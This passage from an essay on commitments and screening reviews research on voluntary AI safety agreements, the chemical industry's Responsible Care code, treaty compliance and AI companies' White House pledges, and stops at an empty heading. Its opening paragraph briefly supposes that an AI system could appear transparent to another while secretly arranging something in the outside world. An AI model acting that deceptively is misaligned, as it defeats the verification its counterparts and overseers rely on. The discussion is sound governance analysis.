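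In theory, parties could remove much of the uncertainty by acting through computer programs that read one another before choosing. A program could cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself and refuse otherwise. Neither side could then gain by switching to a program that cheats, because the other side's program would detect the difference and refuse to cooperate. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, discusses whether future AI systems could make promises this way. She doubts that systems built with current methods could read one another well enough, since they may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Even a system that had made itself easy to read might have secretly arranged something in the outside world beforehand.

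### A model of voluntary AI safety commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines conditional promises with penalties. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

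Putting their main settings into their equations gives each developer these average gains per round:

| Chance of disaster from cutting corners | Both developers are safe | Both cut corners | One cuts corners while the other is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 for the one that cuts corners |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 for the one that cuts corners |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 for the one that cuts corners |

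When the chance of disaster is below about 33 percent, developers earn more if they all cut corners. Above about 78 percent, they have good reason to be safe without any agreement. In between, they would all earn more if they were all safe, but cutting corners tends to spread. At 60 percent, for example, a developer facing a safe rival can raise its gains from 51 to 61 by cutting corners.

Before racing, the developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. Han and colleagues compare five strategies:

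- sign, and be safe if the other developer also signs
- do the same, but also punish a partner that breaks the agreement
- sign, then cut corners anyway
- refuse to sign, and cut corners openly
- refuse to sign, but be safe anyway.

Developers that use either of the first two strategies cut corners if the other side refuses to sign, so a refuser cannot exploit their restraint. Punishment slows the cheat, and also slows the punisher by an amount the researchers vary. The simulation has 100 developers, which tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try another at random.

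When the risk of disaster is low, developers that openly refuse to sign and cut corners on safety come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, most developers sign, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risks, most are safe without signing anything. Not signing therefore suggests an unsafe developer when the risk is low and a safe one when it is high, so a listener can't interpret a refusal without knowing how dangerous the technology is.

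Han and colleagues compare voluntary agreements with a system that punishes anyone who cuts corners, whether or not they signed. If punishing slows the punisher only a little and the corner-cutter a lot, that system discourages corner-cutting even when the risk is low and developers would gain from it. If punishing slows the punisher a lot, much corner-cutting continues when the risk is in the middle range. Voluntary agreements do better in both cases. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheats, and when signers stay safe even if the other side refuses to sign. Some cheats survive when punishment slows the punisher as much as it slows them.

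The case for voluntary agreements is weaker than these results suggest. Developers in the model always discover when a partner has cheated, and they never accuse an innocent one. With a 20 percent chance of detection, a punishment would have to be five times as severe to have the same average effect, but a developer cannot be slowed beyond a complete stop. The model also includes only the developers' gains and losses. By that measure, cutting corners is desirable when the chance of disaster is 20 percent, because the faster race makes up for the developers' own losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, letting developers avoid punishment by refusing to sign could leave the most dangerous projects unpenalized.

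## Industry codes of conduct: who joined and what changed

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) cite American polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished one company from another.

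In October 1989 the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care. The association is now the American Chemistry Council, and chemical industries in about 60 countries have similar programmes.

American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their emissions whether or not their owners have joined the programme. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members and try to separate a pledge's screening effect from its constraining effect, as in the trust-game experiments.

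### What members promised

Every company in the association had to adopt the code, which consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices covering pollution, worker safety, transport, and emergency planning with plants' neighbours. The practices specified procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

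Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. A member of the board described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one for this when King and Lenox wrote.

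Competition law was partly responsible, because it often limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. Lenox adds that trade associations depend on the support of voluntary members, and that a company facing punishment can leave.

### Which companies joined

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. The programme's members included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from the size of its workforce and its branch of the industry, and classed a company as dirty if its plants emitted more than predicted.

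Companies that were dirty for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, and so were companies in dirtier branches. Members also tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. After adjusting for how much companies varied on each measure, a company's size and the dirtiness of its branch each predicted membership more than two and a half times as strongly as how dirty the company was for its branch.

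Large, well-known chemical companies had an honest reason to join, because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies increased after the industry's crisis and decreased after the programme began. The timing fits the idea that the code protected a shared reputation, although fading memories of Bhopal could also have contributed to the decrease. But a better reputation for the industry benefits non-members too. Lenox found that the companies that stayed out tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and he suspects that many were free riders.

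Membership also brought firms a private benefit. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members' plants received fewer planned safety inspections than non-members' plants, and that the inspections of members' plants may have been more lenient.

None of this proves that members were less reliable. A dirty company may join to learn from cleaner ones and may fully intend to improve. Also, most members had not joined because of the code. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 89 percent of the yearly observations of members' plants came from companies that had belonged to the association before the code existed. These companies would have had to give up the association's lobbying and other services to refuse the promise.

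The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence of selection, because they knew that the code came with membership. They too were dirtier than the companies that stayed out, but the link between pollution and joining was weaker. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the programme and no sign that clean ones were leaving to avoid association with them. In the earlier model, reliable parties leave when keeping a promise becomes too burdensome for the trust it earns them. Responsible Care required so little that a clean company had hardly any reason to leave.

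### Whether members reduced pollution

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years that King and Lenox studied. Members had promised "ongoing reduction", and many could truthfully say they were keeping that promise. But non-members' emissions were falling too, so members could have kept the promise without doing anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

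After allowing for size, past emissions and other differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with itself over time. That test has little power, because only the few companies that joined or left provide evidence about the effect of membership. Neither test gave any sign that the programme had helped its members improve.

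Their estimates also show that the industry as a whole improved faster after 1990. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not signed it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits. But other changes around 1990, including government regulation, could also explain the faster improvement.

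A simpler comparison favours the programme. Members' average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members, according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty companies tend to improve faster whether or not they are members. Dirty companies have more easy improvements left to make, and some look dirty only because of a one-off accidental release.

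To estimate the effect of membership itself, researchers need something that influences whether a company joins but affects how much its plants pollute only through membership. Economists call this an instrumental variable. It roughly substitutes for assigning companies to the programme at random. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used two sets of instruments.

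The first set describes the other plants that the same company owns. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The code then costs Dow less to follow, so Dow has more reason to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed there. This reasoning fails if the engineers in New Jersey share what they learn and make it cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana.

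The second set covers whether the company belonged to the association before the code existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry. But heavy polluters may always have had more reason to join an association that lobbies against regulation. If so, past membership partly reflects the difference between companies that using it is supposed to remove.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so this increase would offset nearly four years of decline.

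The draft used fewer plants and reached a milder conclusion. Members' plants polluted roughly a quarter more per employee than otherwise similar plants. After correction for selection, the gap was about 5 percent and not statistically significant, with plausible effects ranging from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Most of the original gap therefore came from who had joined. Because the two versions of the paper differ so much, the evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

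The draft also found that membership had its worst effects at relatively clean plants and may have helped some of the dirtiest ones. This looks more like moral hazard than adverse selection. A company with a good record may have treated the programme's logo as a substitute for further effort, or regulators may have watched it less closely once it joined. Turning away dirty applicants would not have solved either problem.

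### Fewer accidents at the same companies

The code seems to have worked better on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

| Plants | Serious accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
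| Members, estimated with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated without the programme | 4.31 |

Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, 69.3 percent of those that members' plants would have had without it.

Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law classed as hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share had to install strict pollution controls anyway, so the code's pollution requirements cost them little extra and they could join for the good publicity. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that, apart from its effect on joining, the share should not affect accidents, because equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does not prevent falls or tank explosions.

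The size of the effect is doubtful. It implies that, without the programme, members would have had almost four times as many accidents per plant as non-members. Members did own larger plants in more polluting branches, but this is still a very large hidden difference. Matching members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though this method may understate the benefit because it cannot allow for differences that do not appear in the data. The larger estimate is also imprecise. The data contain only 304 accidents, and the result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require.

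Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar model to later data, from 1995 to 2010, and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme may have helped only in its early years, or that other companies caught up. In a 2017 appendix to their later paper on certification and accidents, companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members, the opposite of what Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found. This weakens the earlier study's account of why companies joined, but doesn't refute the study, because the period and the other variables were different.

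If the accident result is at least partly right, it is a problem for any theory that sorts promisers into reliable and unreliable types. The code seems to have changed companies' conduct on safety but not on pollution, and who joined cannot explain the difference because the same companies were involved in both.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute this to the cost of each part of the promise. A serious accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so preventing one often pays for itself. Managers can achieve a lot just by being attentive, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Reducing pollution, however, may require a company to redesign its production process or buy expensive equipment, and the company may gain little because the law did not restrict some of the chemicals. Signed reports and pressure from other chief executives at regional meetings may be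 enough to make a company take inexpensive steps it had neglected, but they are less likely to make it spend millions of dollars.

Other companies also had a stronger interest in preventing a member's accidents than in reducing its toxic releases. After Bhopal, they knew that one member's explosion could hurt them all, while a steady release of toxic chemicals hurt them only if the public noticed and blamed the industry. King and Lenox observe that an association can protect a shared reputation by improving how the public sees its members, without fixing the underlying problem.

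### Outside certification

Outsiders could not easily tell whether members were following the code. Li and colleagues describe a 1992 test in which the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 plants belonging to members and asked nine questions about their policies. Members had promised to make these policies public, but only about one plant in ten answered all nine questions. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information the code required.

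The association then made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005, with renewal every three years. If the lack of outside checks had been the programme's main weakness, members' performance should have improved relative to non-members'.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* tested this with data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Li and colleagues had earlier suggested that auditors could add little because working safely was already in every company's interest.

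That explanation does not fit pollution, where there was more room for improvement. A more likely reason is that the auditors certified management practices. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste and reviews it regularly, even if the company emits as much as before. The studies do not rule out every benefit, because the years after 2005 include a severe recession and an average can hide improvements at some plants.

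King takes a more favourable view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business. He cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 of their plants undergo outside audits. But it gives no figures for comparable non-members, so readers cannot tell how much of the reduction came from the programme.

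### Codes in other industries

Evidence from other programmes is mixed. Li and colleagues cite research that found no evidence that participants in Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary environmental programme for American ski resorts, performed better than other resorts. They also note conflicting findings on whether the 33/50 programme, which the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1991 to reduce toxic emissions, had any effect.

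ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has independent certification. Li and colleagues cite two studies which found that plants improved their environmental performance after adopting it, and one found that early adopters benefited more. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec in which participants did worse than non-participants. Certification alone therefore doesn't explain why some results are good and others bad.

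One study that Li and colleagues cite found lower pollution at plants certified to ISO 9000, a quality management standard that contains no promise to pollute less. Companies that run their plants carefully may be more likely to seek the certificate, or better management may itself reduce waste. In either case, an outsider could learn something about a plant's pollution from its certificate.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of American nuclear plant operators that inspects its members' plants. It has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which once ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But the nuclear industry has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition among them, so an operator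 that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that did not.

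## Treaties: do they select compliant states or change behaviour?

Members of Responsible Care could keep their promise of "ongoing reduction" without doing anything new, and states may likewise comply with treaties without changing their behaviour. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, counts about 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties. Most have no strong outside enforcement, yet researchers have generally found that governments comply with the treaties they sign.

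In the 1990s some scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that compliance with treaties was high even though hardly anyone enforced it, and that most violations called for better management rather than punishment. A government that misses a deadline, for example, may lack trained inspectors or may have misread a vague clause. On this managerial view, help and clearer rules are also the way to achieve more ambitious cooperation.

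In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted that compliance is high but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. Compliance is often high because governments write the treaties and choose which ones to join, so the treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway. Selection explains less where states do break their promises, and there Downs and colleagues found that self-interest and enforcement both matter.

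Suppose ten countries each catch 95 tonnes of fish a year and agree to a limit of 100 tonnes each. All ten comply, but the treaty saves no fish. If they later lower the limit to 60, each country gains by exceeding it, and their compliance with the old limit is no evidence that they will obey the new one without inspections or penalties. The keep rate can also make a treaty look worse than it is. If every country catches 70 tonnes under the limit of 60, all ten break the treaty, but each catches 25 tonnes less than before.

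### Currency restrictions and the IMF

The best-known attempt to measure how much a treaty changes behaviour concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. A government that is short of foreign currency may stop its residents from buying dollars to pay for imports. IMF members that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict such payments. They cannot formally withdraw their acceptance, and the IMF does not directly reward members that sign or punish those that don't.

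In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons argued that governments sign to reassure markets, because breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation. Fearon calls this tying hands. After allowing for economic and other measurable differences, Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than non-signatories to restrict payments.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But the IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. Even long before signing, these countries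 were less likely to have restrictions than countries that never signed.

Suppose 50 out of 100 governments privately want free currency markets. These governments restrict payments in 20 percent of years, and the other 50 do so in 80 percent, whether or not they sign a treaty against restrictions. If 40 governments from the first group sign and only ten from the second, signatories restrict payments in 32 percent of years and non-signatories in 68 percent. A researcher who cannot see what governments want might credit the treaty with the whole gap of 36 points, although it changed nothing. If signing also reduced restrictions by 10 points, the gap would be 46 points, and the researcher could not tell from the raw figures how much of it came from screening and how much from constraint.

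Experimenters in the trust game could randomly replace a promise with a blank sheet, but researchers can't randomly assign treaties. They can compare countries with similar trade, income and growth, but this separates a treaty's effect from selection only if those statistics capture countries' motives for joining.

Von Stein therefore tried to infer the hidden motive. She first estimates how likely each country is to sign, given its measurable circumstances. Some countries sign even though their estimated probability is low, which suggests that they have a reason the data don't capture. If these countries also restrict payments less than their circumstances predict, the same hidden reason probably explains both decisions. She measures this link as a correlation and removes its influence from the estimated effect of the treaty.

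Among signatories, the hidden factors that led countries to sign also made them considerably less likely to restrict payments (correlation −0.53). Among non-signatories the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Von Stein suggests that the IMF could stop governments that were not ready from signing but could not make ready ones sign.

After this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restore restrictions in its first year without them and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concludes that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Qualifying to sign takes political effort, so a government that plans to bring restrictions back has little reason to try. Investors can then rely on a signature as a signal even if it doesn't constrain the government, just as employers in Spence's model can rely on education as a signal even if it doesn't make workers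 more productive.

### Whether a treaty can do both

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. A government usually has to win political support to ratify a treaty, so a government that doesn't expect to comply often won't bother. A government that joins has staked its reputation, and it may try harder to keep its word in a crisis it had not foreseen. Simmons describes research by Lisa Martin which found that American presidents typically use formal treaties, which are harder to get approved, for their most valuable international agreements. She also cites survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law, but she warns that survey opinions don't translate easily into pressure at elections.

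The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the improvement before signing. Simmons and Hopkins argue that it may be one of the treaty's effects, since a government that plans to sign has good reason to get into the habit of complying first. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, noting that countries were least likely to have restrictions in the year they signed and more likely to have them afterwards, which is odd for a government trying to build a reputation.

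Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model with and without the correction for hidden motives. The table shows the estimated percentage-point reduction in the chance of restrictions, by time since a country last had them.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| With the correction | 10 | 13 | 1 |

The correction removes only about 4 points in the first year and 3 in the second. Most of the drop from Simmons's original 27 points must therefore come from other choices, especially how each model allows for the time since the last restrictions. This weakens the case that hidden motives explain her result, but it does little to defend the result itself, because the original estimate was fragile if reasonable statistical choices can halve it. The second-year estimate in the bottom row is also so imprecise that the true effect could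 be zero.

Simmons and Hopkins make a more technical objection, that von Stein's model cannot produce reliable estimates because it includes a variable marking the years after a country has signed. This variable identifies signatories almost perfectly, so the model predicts 1,232 signatures with near certainty. The method also needs a valid instrument, as the studies of Responsible Care did, and they say von Stein gives no reason to think her variables qualify.

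Their own method was to try to pair each of 66 countries that signed with one that did not sign but had behaved similarly over the previous four years. As evidence of a government's political will, they used its openness to foreign capital, its membership of the main world trade agreement and how democratic it was. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, with plausible effects ranging from 4 to 43 points.

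Matching cannot account for motives that the data don't record. It also left out many of the countries that had liberalised well before signing. Nearly two thirds of the matched signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed, and the IMF generally did not let countries sign with restrictions in place. Part of the sudden improvement may therefore reflect a condition of signing. A government that had just decided to open its currency market would have removed its restrictions and signed at about the same time, while the country it was matched with had made no such decision.

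Yonatan Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) tries to measure governments' motives from their whole record of treaty ratification. Political scientists often place legislators on a scale by looking at who votes with whom. Lupu treated ratifications like votes to estimate each government's attitude to treaties. He then compared governments that had joined a particular human rights treaty with governments that had similar attitudes but had not joined. He found that the United Nations (UN) convention on discrimination against women improved respect for women's rights, but found no significant effect for the Convention against Torture or the covenant on civil and political rights.

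A government's general attitude to treaties is better evidence of its motives than its country's growth rate, but it may be a poor guide to how the government views a particular treaty. A dictator may ratify conventions on road signs and whaling and still intend to torture his opponents.

### Why governments that torture joined a treaty against it

Countries that join the UN's 1984 Convention against Torture promise to prevent torture and to prosecute or extradite people suspected of it. Many governments that torture have joined, which suggests that governments sometimes join treaties they don't mean to keep.

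In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined 166 countries over nearly 40 years. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally treated people better than countries that had not, so selection was not adverse overall. But after she controlled for other influences, ratification often went with worse practices than expected. Hathaway suggests that a government can win approval by expressing support for a treaty's aims. Because outsiders do little to monitor or enforce these treaties, ratifying may even relieve pressure for real change.

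Her later article, *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, argued that the danger to a government of joining a treaty comes mostly from its own courts and citizens. A democracy with a poor record has reason to stay out, because people at home could use the treaty against it, while a dictatorship with an equally poor record has much less to fear. In the earlier model of penalties, the expected penalty for breaking the promise is high for the democracy and close to zero for the dictatorship.

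In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), James Vreeland found that dictatorships that practised torture were more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture than those that did not. He attributes this to opposition parties. Where a dictator allows none, few people dare to challenge him, so he tortures less, and nobody can press him for concessions. Where he allows several parties, some of their supporters go further than he will tolerate and are imprisoned and tortured. But the parties also have some influence, and joining the convention is a small concession he can make to them. On this explanation, allowing several parties leads to both the torture and the signature, so the dictator need not have joined to hide anything.

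In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued that signing can show a dictator's determination to stay in power. If he joins and goes on torturing, other countries have grounds to prosecute him should he ever lose power. His opponents can see that this gives him more reason to use any means to stay. Signing then works much like tying hands, except that it commits him to repression. They report that authoritarian governments that signed faced less domestic opposition and lasted longer in office. However, dictators who already felt secure may have been more willing to risk signing.

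British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in 1998, and the judges who considered his extradition relied on the Convention against Torture, which his own government had ratified ten years earlier. The case shows that ratifying could put a dictator at risk of extradition. But many dictators had joined before any such arrest, so it is doubtful that many of them, or of their opponents, saw signing as dangerous.

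The right response to a dictator signing a treaty depends on why he signed. If he wanted a better image, foreign governments should not reward him for signing. If he was giving way to opposition parties, they may have some power to build on. If he was threatening those parties, they have reason to be more afraid than before he signed.

The data on torture are also uncertain. Researchers usually take them from the annual reports of organisations such as Amnesty International, which now look harder for abuses and count more acts as torture than they once did. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss adjusted for these rising standards and found that members of the torture convention had better human rights records than non-members, contrary to earlier research. This makes the adverse selection look less widespread, though it would not show that the convention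 improved anyone's conduct.

### What a set of memberships reveals

Kaplow argues in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that several treaties on the same subject can reveal how far a state was willing to go. A single treaty can reveal only whether it was willing to join. Suppose one state would accept only weak rules, a second would go as far as moderate rules, and a third would accept strict ones. If the only treaty on offer is weak, all three join and look alike. If a moderate and a strict treaty are also available, their choices show how strict a treaty each will accept.

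Kaplow applies this idea to agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. The best known is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members promise to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear sites. Members were supposed to have an inspection agreement in force within 18 months, but took nearly ten years on average. As late as 1995, only 55 percent had a comprehensive agreement. Since 1997, members have also had the option of a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Countries with little nuclear material can choose an agreement with far fewer obligations. An observer can therefore learn more from which checks a state accepts than from its NPT membership alone.

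Nearly every state belongs to the NPT, and nine states sought nuclear weapons while they were members. Kaplow used a method similar to Lupu's to score each state's support for non-proliferation each year, based on 22 agreements. The NPT ranked only in the middle for how much membership reveals about a state's preferences. Among states other than the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, those with active weapons programmes had lower scores on average. Joining many agreements was therefore some evidence of restraint, though far from proof.

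Other governments seem to have used this information. Kaplow studied their responses between 1957 and 2001 to states that had nuclear weapons or were trying to build them. Where the risk of sanctions was already substantial, the yearly chance that another government would threaten or impose them was about 9 percentage points lower for states with high scores than for those with low scores. The chance that one would consider a military attack was about 10 points lower. One explanation is that a state with many memberships seems easier to persuade and less dangerous if persuasion fails.

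States that belonged to the NPT were more likely to face sanctions. This fits the idea that misconduct angers others more when it breaks a well-known legal promise. The finding also means a listener cannot simply count treaties, because one membership can raise the penalty for misconduct while others reduce it.

Kaplow accounts for alliances and for how similarly the two governments vote at the UN, but friendly states may still receive lenient treatment for reasons these measures miss. If a long list of memberships does lead to leniency, a government that secretly wants nuclear weapons has a reason to join the least burdensome agreements. Kaplow argues that most of the agreements involve some burden, such as reporting or inspections, and that outsiders put little pressure on states to join the obscure ones. Memberships are informative as long as those burdens are heavier for a state with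 something to hide than for an innocent one.

### Strict treaties with few members

A treaty that screens well may be too demanding for most states to join. Political scientists call a treaty deep if it requires members to do much more than they would have done anyway, and shallow if it does not.

In another invented example, 100 countries of equal size would each cut their pollution by 5 percent without a treaty. The largest cut they would accept ranges evenly from 5 to 55 percent. Countries join if they would accept the cut the treaty requires, and every member makes exactly that cut.

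| Cut required | Members | Average extra cut across all 100 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 0 points |
| 15% | 80 | 8 points |
| 30% | 50 | 12.5 points |
| 45% | 20 | 8 points |

Every treaty in the table has a perfect keep rate. The one that every country joins achieves nothing, a possibility that Downs and colleagues raised. The treaties with 80 and 20 members achieve the same amount, and the one that achieves the most leaves out half the countries.

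Real negotiators have a harder choice, because a country's willingness to act often depends on what others do. If factories move from members to non-members, each country that stays out makes membership less attractive to the rest, and a deep treaty can collapse. Wide membership matters even more when one outsider can undo everyone else's restraint. But countries willing to accept a 45 percent cut may achieve more among themselves than in a large group whose terms must suit its most reluctant member.

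The example also assumes that members keep their word however much they have promised. In practice, a larger cut gives them more reason to cheat, so a deeper treaty needs better checks and stronger penalties. These can deter even reliable states from joining.

Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that democracies are particularly wary of treaties that are hard to comply with. Leaders whom voters can remove face higher audience costs (the political penalties for breaking a public promise), so they have more reason to think carefully before joining.

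They tested this on 213 environmental treaties that were open to countries worldwide. They classed a treaty as "hard law" if it had at least three of four features: a way to enforce its rules, a way to monitor members, precise requirements and a procedure for settling disputes. About half qualified. Treaties with a larger share of democracies among their members were less likely to be hard law. They estimate that the odds of being hard law are about 30 percent lower for a treaty whose members are 60 percent democracies than for one with 40 percent.

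Earlier research found that democracies are more likely than other states to join environmental treaties. The two findings can both be true if democracies join more treaties but prefer those that leave them room to adapt. If so, a democracy's refusal to join a strict treaty can be a sign that it takes promises seriously, as in the earlier model where all the refusers were reliable. It can also mean that the government doesn't want to do what the treaty requires.

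Böhmelt and Butkutė counted each treaty's members in 2006, decades after governments wrote some of the treaties. They cannot tell whether democracies avoided hard-law treaties or insisted on softer terms during negotiations, and some members were probably not yet democracies when they joined. A hard-law treaty can also lack depth. It can set a precise target and provide for close monitoring and dispute settlement, yet require nothing that its members were not already doing.

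## AI developers' safety pledges and how far they were kept

AI developers' safety pledges resemble the softer environmental treaties more than hard law. In 2023, the White House obtained the first major set, eight promises from 15 companies. It attached no penalties and set up no way to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public documents to estimate how well the companies had kept their promises.

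### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 points, using the original wording, and looked for evidence that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company 1 or 0 on each point. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

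| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change | 35% |
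| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83.3 percent, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3 percent. The average was 53.3 percent.

The score for labelling is misleading because half of the companies got full marks only because they made no audio or image models to label. The lowest score concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives Palantir full marks in the detailed scores but none in the text. Without those marks, the average falls to 17 percent.

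A zero means Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, which doesn't prove the company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything. Describing exactly how a company guards its model weights might help a thief, so silence about security is weak evidence of neglect. Silence about rewards for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, since a reward works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment covering those rewards.

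A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step where the wording was vague. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

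The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. Every company published its models' capabilities, as promised, but doing so is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let a public body test their models. The pattern resembles that of Responsible Care, whose members seem to have done more where it cost them little. Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so nobody can tell from the scores which steps they would have taken anyway.

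Signatories could also dispute which models the promises covered. The July version applied to models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 or any other model then available, so a July signatory could have argued that it did not cover a new but weaker model. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

### Why early signatories scored higher

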